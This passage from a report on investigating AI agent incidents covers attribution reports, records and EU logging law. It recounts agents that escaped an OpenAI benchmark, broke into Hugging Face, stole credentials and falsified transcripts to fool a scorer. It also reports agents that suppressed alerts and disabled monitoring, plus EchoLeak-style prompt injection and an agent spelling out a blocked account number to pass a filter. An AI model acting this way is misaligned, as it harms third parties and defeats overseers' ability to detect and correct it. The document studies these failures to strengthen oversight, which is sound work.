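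| Cognitive errors | failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | the agent treats the block as a matter of wording | the model's reasoning, replies and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use the last class to describe faults in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does. They accept that the classes overlap, but the distinction matters because each class suggests a different remedy, often for a different organisation to carry out.

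Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' emails and documents. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the software had failed to filter the instructions and the disclosure, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning. To judge Microsoft's repair, they would need documentation of the defences before and after it.

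To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and its settings, including any random seed. If the provider has withdrawn that version, a rerun with its successor may not reproduce what happened.

The three classes don't separately cover the employee's approval or the manager's decision about what the approval screen would show. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has levels for supervision and the organisation. A firm whose agents work with people should add a fourth class for human and organisational decisions, or it will tend to find causes only in the software.

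### What an attribution report should contain

A report on the disclosed email could look like this, with invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The email disclosed an account number. The agent obtained it through a query that didn't need it and spelled it out in words after a block. Content rule version 7 passed the new draft, and an employee approved it. |
| Evidence and its author | The recipient's copy of the email; the mail server's log; the database's log of the query; the harness's record of both drafts, checked against an outside ledger; the approval system's copy of the screen. |
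| Alternatives tested | Unchanged run: 14 of 20 reruns disclosed the number. Number removed from the record: 0 of 20. Block notice that names the forbidden field: 3 of 20. Revised content rule applied to draft 2: blocked. |
| Confidence | High that the number came from the query. High that removing it would have greatly reduced the risk. Low on whether a fuller screen would have changed this employee's decision. |
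| Missing records | The model's reasoning, which the provider encrypts. Whether the employee scrolled to the end of the draft. |
| Human role | The employee saw a summary that didn't mention the block. A manager chose that screen, and another employee set the agent's access to customer data. |

The finding should state each claim separately, because the evidence for each may differ. Matching text in two systems supports the claim that the number came from the query. It does not establish the agent's purpose, so it cannot support a claim that the agent was trying to get round the rule.

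The report should name who wrote each piece of evidence, so readers can see how much of the case depends on the harness. It should also say whether each cause was identified by reading the log or by reruns. For reruns, it should give their number and how closely the unchanged ones matched the original. As with planted cases, 20 clean results are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

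The report should also include alternative explanations that failed. If the investigator had suspected the standing instructions, changed them and still seen 13 disclosures in 20 reruns, omitting that result could lead the firm to waste time on the same explanation. The section on missing records should explain how each one could change the conclusion. A missing record that could clear the employee is much more important than one that affects only the timing of a draft.

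### Cause, blame and liability

The employee's approval was a cause of the disclosure, because the email would not have gone out without it. But whether the employee is to blame also depends on what they could have known, how much time they had and whether they could realistically have refused. If the screen showed a harmless summary, most of the moral responsibility may lie with whoever designed it. If it showed the full draft and the employee approved it after one second, the employee is more to blame, though a manager who expected hundreds of approvals a day would share the blame.

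Legal responsibility has its own rules. A court may hold a firm responsible for what its agent did even if no employee acted badly, as happened with Air Canada's chatbot, and a person may act carelessly without breaking any law. An attribution report can supply facts for a legal case, but its author shouldn't write "liable" when the evidence shows only that a different action would have changed the outcome.

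The delegation chain doesn't establish who caused a failure either. Nian and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely an open problem. They suggest recovering the whole network of interactions, instead of a single chain, when a result comes from agents' joint behaviour.

A purely causal test also cannot identify who or what was at fault. If the customer had never asked about the parcel, there would have been no email, yet nobody would call the question a mistake. The replacement test excludes the question only because somebody has already decided which actions count as mistakes. Chen and colleagues also consider whose job it was to catch an error. Both are sensible judgements about how people and software should behave, but readers can dispute them only if the report states them. When a report attributes the failure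 to the agent, it must also cover the people who chose the agent's tools, rules and access, because they can change those choices and answer for them.

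## What the records showed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had logs, both published accounts of the incident, and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. This makes the case a good test of how useful such records are in a real incident.

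The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI reports that an unreleased research model was behind most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol behind the rest, and that both lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. When agents couldn't solve a task legitimately, they looked for ways to cheat and shared what they found on a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal services. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

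### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before its agents reached Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | no response described |
| 27 June | a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
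| 5 July | after the service holding the board failed, responders found that it had an unauthorised administrator | took the service offline, preserved its storage, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

By 8 July, agents had set up a new board on the rebuilt service.

The monitors raised an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in, and the responders found the message board. But OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board, or realise how much the communication between agents mattered, when they dealt with the failure in July. The people who handled the next alert needed a record of the June finding and of the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons. A decision record would have shown whether they misjudged the risk or lacked some of the facts.

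OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on an unfamiliar problem. An alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which nobody did in June.

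A new rule addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that language models sort the company's security data to separate real signals from noise, and that a combination of these signals exposed the attack. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

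The company then had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It used analysis agents to build a timeline, list the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The agents did in hours what would normally take days.

The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Any firm that expects to use a model to investigate an attack should test beforehand whether the model will process the evidence.

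Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical timeline. By then the company had recovered about 17,600 actions, made between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, from logs left on a code sandbox that the attacker had used. The recovery was partly luck, since a more careful attacker might have erased those logs.

The reconstruction established what the agents had accessed. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it didn't yet know whether customers' data had been affected. According to its later account, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

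The log of actions didn't identify the attacker. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. It thought the model might be either a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one. The log also began too late to include the communication between agents in May and June. Even the later timeline refers to "the agent", although hundreds of agents took part.

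### How the two companies found that they had the same case

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the first confirmed theft of information from Hugging Face. Agents had started to break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a monitoring tool detected unusual use of their accounts. The alert had no direct connection to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only from Hugging Face.

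Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as login keys. The alert helped the investigation but did little to limit the damage that afternoon.

The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, Hugging Face had already done so because they had been stolen in its own incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. With three matches, the two companies could be fairly sure they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

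If Hugging Face already had the server's name when OpenAI called on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner by comparing their records. It helped that both had kept lists of credentials, server names and accounts, which they could compare without sharing their full logs. Agent identifiers like those Chan and colleagues proposed would probably not have helped, because agents that log in with stolen credentials are unlikely to identify themselves.

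The agents were also difficult to tell apart inside OpenAI. Many runs used the same login for the service that held the message board, so the login couldn't identify which agent had written a message. To find out, investigators had to match messages with the transcripts of individual runs.

### The evidence that METR and Redwood examined

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their evidence came mainly from a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

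OpenAI initially gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but not how many of the board's users stayed out of it. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped the first and covered nearly all the agents that had used the main board. The new evidence led to substantial changes in the report. For example, METR had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

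To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's messages, but that the transcripts included only a little over 90% of the activity, because resets had erased parts of some runs and others broke off early. Any auditor with two logs of the same events could use this method, but it can't detect an agent that read the board without writing to it, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the same internal service, a figure that METR found plausible but didn't examine closely.

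The board may have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control of the service to edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages earlier but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed much, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check. If OpenAI had sent a daily hash of the board to an outside timestamping service, the investigators could have ruled out later changes to the messages from the week of the attack.

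The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are adequate for charting activity by the hour, but would be a weak basis for deciding which of two agents acted first.

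### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained a command that differed from the one the agent had run, or a result that differed from the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, since the automated search missed several cases the investigators already knew of, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

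The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR read, they reasoned about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people. They showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning, even though that record would have exposed them immediately, and METR doesn't know why. Investigators shouldn't count on agents leaving that record alone in future, especially if agents learn that people use it as evidence.

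OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, because the false entries were in the transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR. OpenAI may have meant that no agent altered a log after the event, and METR found no successful case of that either. Or OpenAI's monitors may read a different copy of the transcripts. Neither report resolves this, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before both were published.

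If the first explanation is right, both claims can be true, because the log may have preserved every entry as it arrived, including the false ones. A hash chain would not have helped, but an external record of the commands that ran might have exposed the false entries.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The published accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators, as quoted by Schneier, believe it was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes it similarly. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

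METR's explanation seems better supported. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from their actions, and a search for solutions looks much like a search for information about scoring. METR could read the agents' messages and reasoning, which showed that many were already convinced their tasks had no solution. But OpenAI had the same transcripts and more, so even full records left room for disagreement. Which explanation is right affects what the company should fix. Better protection for the solutions wouldn't discourage an agent that thinks no solution exists, but removing the impossible tasks might.

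The investigators couldn't test this by rerunning the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and didn't let them query it. OpenAI ran a related comparison and found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers use. This suggests that the test's bare set-up contributed a great deal. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model or give the number of runs.

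### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to get through them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and it often left out the most important findings.

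The analysis agents also made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

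GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the investigators were using copies of a model under investigation to read the evidence. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having another company's model read at least a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

The risk of error depends on the finding. The size of the board and the number of transcripts are simple counts. The 7% figure comes from an automated search, but investigators can check any transcript that it flags. General statements about what motivated the agents are the most open to error, because they depend on which passages the analysis agents chose and how they summarised them. The investigators checked what they could by hand and expect that some errors remain.

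### The terms of access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, and they state at the top of the report that the company removed nothing important without disclosure in the report. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so others appear only in paraphrase. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

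One objection is that a company under investigation shouldn't decide what the public may read about it. Readers can't judge the importance of a passage they have never seen, so they have to rely on the investigators' judgment. The investigators also had a reason to accommodate the company, because they need companies to invite them back.

METR acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stand by their claims and conclusions. METR accepted computing credits but no payment. It praises OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data when asked, and hopes the visit will set a precedent.

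The defence is reasonable but incomplete. Without these terms there might have been no independent account, and the published report contains findings that are awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts. But the pressure METR describes would affect tone and emphasis more than individual facts, and readers can't detect that from a statement about redactions.

The limits on scope may matter more than the redactions. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about which models were involved and how and why they behaved that way. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's response. Nearly all the evidence was from 7 to 13 July, which left out the activity in May and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. So the investigators didn't examine why staff let the test continue in June or why the next alert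 didn't come until 19 July, and the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of both.

### Later disclosures and California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and the company's wider safety practices. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping their test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet tested the claims.

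On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. Detection was therefore much faster than in July, and most of the delay came between the alarm and the decision to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said it was working on a way to end tests automatically if staff didn't respond to an alert.

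The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell how serious the 50 or so undisclosed ones were. An organisation whose systems an agent entered may not know to look for signs of it. The complaint lists Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and the code repository RubyGems among those affected. Hugging Face had its own alarm. Without one, it would have depended on OpenAI to notice and get in touch.

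METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and links to an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's statement that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A firm in that position needs a separate record of whether its monitors were running, kept where the agents can't access it. Without that record, a log with no alerts could mean either that nothing happened or that the monitor was off.

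| Case | Decisive record | Missing record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, as seen by Hugging Face | about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs on a sandbox the attacker had used | who ran the agents, and their reasoning | about two and a half days to cut off access; a further week to learn whose agents they were |
| Intrusion, as seen by OpenAI | stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's list | the reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June | eight days from the first confirmed theft to the alert; one more to connect the cases |
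| METR and Redwood's investigation | the message board, matched with about 1,300 transcripts | exact times of actions, activity lost in resets, and nearly everything outside 7 to 13 July | first visit 16 days after the attack ended |
| Training run of 20 September (alleged) | an alert within minutes | a public account of what reviewers knew before they stopped the run | about two hours from detection to human intervention |

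## Who must keep the records, for how long, and who may read them

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, doesn't yet require firms to log what their agents do. Its logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those rules until at least December 2027. Privacy law already limits what a log may contain.

### Which agents the EU rules cover

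The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, one covers stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. A bank's agent that assesses loan applicants would probably be high-risk. The email firm's agent, which answers questions about parcels, probably wouldn't be, so the Act would not require a log of its run even after 2027.

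The EU AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. *Article 12*, from the annotated copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a party that develops a system and either places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as a party that uses the system. A firm that builds an agent around another company's model for its own use can be both.

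The amended *Article 113* sets the dates:

| Duty | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | 12 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Human oversight | 14 | the same |
| Providers keep logs | 19 | the same |
| Deployers keep logs and supervise the system | 26 | the same |
| Monitoring after release | 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 |

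Until December 2027, it is unclear which systems, if any, a provider must report serious incidents for. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the duty to report these incidents started in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those the EU postponed.

### What the log must contain

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring.

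The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For all other systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

If the email agent were high-risk, its provider might argue that the firm's two-entry log was enough, since a database query and a sent email are the events that affect people. An auditor could reply that the blocked draft is also relevant because it is a sign of risk. The auditor has the better argument, but the text doesn't settle the question. It doesn't mention tool calls, sub-agents, delegation or approvals, or say whether the harness alone may write the log.

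It is also unclear when giving an agent a new tool counts as a substantial modification. The Act's definition covers changes that the provider didn't foresee in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affect the system's compliance or change its intended purpose. Suppose a firm approves an agent to read calendars, and the agent later gains access to payments. If the provider foresaw this in its original assessment, the change may not count, even if the agent can now do much more harm.

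Sirkkavaara (2026) asks in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion site hosted by the Commission, whether firms should log agents by action, by session or in daily totals. He calls this the largest uncertainty he hears about from deployers. He has an interest in the answer because he promotes his own logging software, which logs by action, but the text of the law does leave the question open.

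### How long to keep it

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

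Keeping logs for six months would easily cover the disclosed email, since the complaint arrived the next day. But a customer who receives unsuitable mortgage advice may not notice for years, and a bank that deleted its logs after six months might struggle to argue that this period was appropriate to the system's purpose. Storage is not a good reason for deleting them so soon, since six months of full agent logs, at the volumes and price assumed earlier, would take up about 2.2 terabytes and cost less than $50 a month.

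Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If a vendor runs the harness on its own servers, the deployer may have no logs to keep and must rely on the vendor's. The company that serves the model may hold the only readable copy of the model's reasoning, but it isn't necessarily the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 19 may not apply to it. A deployer should therefore settle in the contract which logs each company keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over.

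### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how a firm should prove that the oversight was effective.

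Sirkkavaara argues that a firm needs a recorded decision, with a reason, for every consequential action. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data could do serious damage through steps that each look harmless, so approving the model once before release isn't enough. In a reply to the post, Remy Wehrung objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. He adds that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a few to people, and that nobody can test the reasons for a permission without seeing how the agent used it.

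Auditors need both kinds of record. In the email case, they need to know who gave the agent access to account numbers and what the agent did with them. Wehrung's warning about excessive supervision is a good argument against having people approve every action, but a much weaker one against recording every action.

### Reports after a serious incident

Providers must also monitor their systems after release. *Article 72*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Some of that data may come from deployers, and unless the deployers remove customers' details, those details could reach a provider the customers have never heard of.

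Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report such an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report must arrive within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

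Reruns and other tests of causation could easily take longer than that, so the provider may send an incomplete report first. A more serious weakness is that the deadline depends on someone noticing the incident, so firms with worse monitoring get more time to report. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, and to tell the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer testing whether a new content rule would have stopped the email should therefore save the old version of the system and test the rule on a copy.

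A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk, it must also suspend use.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft for consultation on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as one purpose of the reports, since an authority that receives several can spot a pattern that no single provider would see. Another purpose is to make providers, and to some extent users, accountable.

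### Models that never reach the market

Under separate rules in the Act, providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm must secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties start only when a provider places a model on the market. They therefore don't cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

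The duties might still cover part of the incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already available to customers. But if an unreleased model had acted alone, the reporting rules might not have applied, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

There is a reasonable case for exempting experiments, since researchers would otherwise have to report every odd result. That reason no longer applies once a model reaches another organisation's systems. It would be better to base the reporting duty on whether the model affected anyone outside the company, regardless of whether the company sells it.

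### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus covers agents in more detail than the AI Act does, though it isn't binding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July after a meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

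The report divides the work among the agent's developer, its deployer and whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents.

| Party | Duty | Example from the email run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | build logging for inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect it | record both drafts as well as the sent email |
| Deployer | adapt the logging to its own use, protect the log from tampering, and set up alerts | raise an alarm when an email follows a blocked draft |
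| Operator of the orchestration layer | keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations | connect the email agent's handover to the records agent's query |

This division is sensible because each party is responsible for the work it can control. The hardest case is when two organisations' agents deal with each other directly, because each organisation may operate its own orchestration layer and the report doesn't specify which of them must join the two halves of the trail. The report also calls for developers to log reasoning, including rejected plans, but doesn't require the company that serves the model to make that reasoning readable.

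Bengio and colleagues claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. Article 12, one of their main examples, requires automatic logs and some traceability, but it doesn't mention tampering or chains of decisions.

### Missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn general duties like these into specific requirements, and their lateness is one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, explains that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national supervision made compliance harder than expected.

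More time won't help much if the new standards don't cover agents. Sirkkavaara thinks the European standards being prepared mostly deal with assessing models rather than governing individual actions during a run, though he invited corrections. OpenTelemetry's conventions are closer to what an auditor needs, but they are unfinished and were not written as legal requirements.

Official work elsewhere is also at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues report that one Chinese standards committee tells operators of large models to log system and user activity, while another is developing standards for identifying agents. In the United States, NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. Firms that need a log format now will have to design one themselves and will probably have to convert it later.

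### What a full log reveals

A log detailed enough for an auditor also contains a lot of information about the people it mentions. A full log of the email run would include the customer's name, account number and delivery, along with the employee's instructions, the screen they saw and how many seconds they spent on it. A poorly designed harness might also record working passwords. Google warns in its guidance on securing agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, that logs become targets for attackers. A stolen log could expose every customer the agent had dealt with, whereas the disclosed email went to only one recipient.

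If the email firm is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to its log. The firm may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and must delete the data when that purpose ends. But the firm would have trouble following the GDPR's rules on data breaches without a log. It must document every breach of personal data, and it must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

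Data minimisation works best before anything reaches the log. If the records agent had requested only the customer's name and delivery status, the log would not contain the account number. The firm can hide or restrict access to parts of the log that hold data an agent does need.

### Redaction that leaves the rules checkable

Redaction means removing sensitive details or replacing them with something less revealing. If it removes a field that a rule depends on, the rule becomes undecidable, just as if the harness had never recorded the field. The firm therefore has to consider its rules when it decides what to redact.

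| Rule | Redaction that makes it uncheckable | Redaction that keeps it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| No email may contain an account number | replace the whole draft with "customer data removed" | replace only the number, with the label "account number" |
| An email may contain only the recipient's own account number | replace every account number with the same label | replace each number with its own code, the same wherever that number appears |
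| The person who requested an email may not approve it | replace both names with "an employee" | replace each name with a consistent code |
| Someone must approve an email before the agent sends it | keep only the date of each event | keep the order of events |

Removing exact times, which looks like the least harmful of these redactions, can make the approval rule impossible to check. A firm might well remove them to avoid tracking how fast its employees work, but the approval at 14:02:13 and the sending at 14:02:14 would then show only the same date. If the two records came from separate systems, nobody could tell which event happened first.

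Redaction software also makes mistakes. If it recognises account numbers only when they appear as digits, it will hide the number in draft 1 and leave it in draft 2, where the agent spelled it out in words. The log would then contain the same disclosure as the email, and anyone who trusted the redaction might share the log widely. The error would also mislead an auditor, because only draft 1 would carry the label "account number". Serious complaints therefore still require a restricted copy of the original text.

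### Hashed values and separate keys

A hash can serve as the consistent code in the table, since the same account number always produces the same hash. But a short number is easy to recover from a plain hash, unlike a long, unpredictable text. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so someone who can test a million a second could find the match in under two minutes.

A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret key $k$ in the calculation:

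$$c = \text{HMAC}(k, x)$$

Here $x$ is the account number, $c$ is the code written to the log, and HMAC is a standard method of combining a key with a hash function. An auditor can see that two codes match, but can't test guesses at the account number without the key, so the people who read the log should not have it. The codes are still personal data when the firm holds them, because it can use the key to link them to customers.

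The firm can also encrypt each customer's text with a different key. To erase one customer's data, it deletes that customer's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. The hash chain will still verify if it covers the encrypted text. However, losing a key by accident also destroys the evidence permanently, so the firm needs a protected copy of each key and must delete that copy too when erasing that customer's data.

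### Access inside the firm

Few people need to read the whole log. Surapani and colleagues explain that role-based access control assigns permissions to roles. Under attribute-based access control, permissions also depend on other facts, such as the type of data and the circumstances of the request. A firm could combine the two by letting its auditors read a customer's messages only while that customer has an open complaint.

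| Reader | What they need | What the firm can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer fixing a fault | steps, errors and software versions | names and message text, in most cases |
| Person reviewing alarms | the text of the flagged run | all other runs |
| Line manager | totals for the team | one employee's approval times |
| Auditor handling a complaint | the full run, including both drafts and the approval screen | unrelated customers and runs |
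| Employee who approved the email | their own decision and the screen they saw | other employees' decisions |

The firm should also record who reads the log, and store that record where those readers can't change it. Otherwise, an employee could look up a neighbour's account without anyone finding out.

Approval records are the most difficult records for employees. An investigator needs to know how long each approval took, but a manager could use the same timings to rank staff or push them to work faster. Staff who expect this might leave the approval screen open longer without reading it, which would make the timings worthless as evidence. The firm could encrypt individual timings and require both a privacy officer and a workforce representative to approve access after an incident.

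Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They then have a chance to object, but the employer doesn't need their agreement. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. If the email firm had a model score its reviewers, the scoring system might be high-risk even though the email agent isn't.

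Deleting all records of individual approvals would be the wrong solution, because the employee who approved the disclosed email may need the stored screen to show that it never mentioned the block.

### Deletion

A firm can delete records in stages. It could keep the full text of ordinary runs for six months, then delete the text but keep the times, rule versions, results and keyed hashes for another two years. When someone complains, the firm should suspend deletion for the runs involved. The GDPR lets people ask a firm to erase their data, with exceptions, including for data the firm needs for a legal claim.

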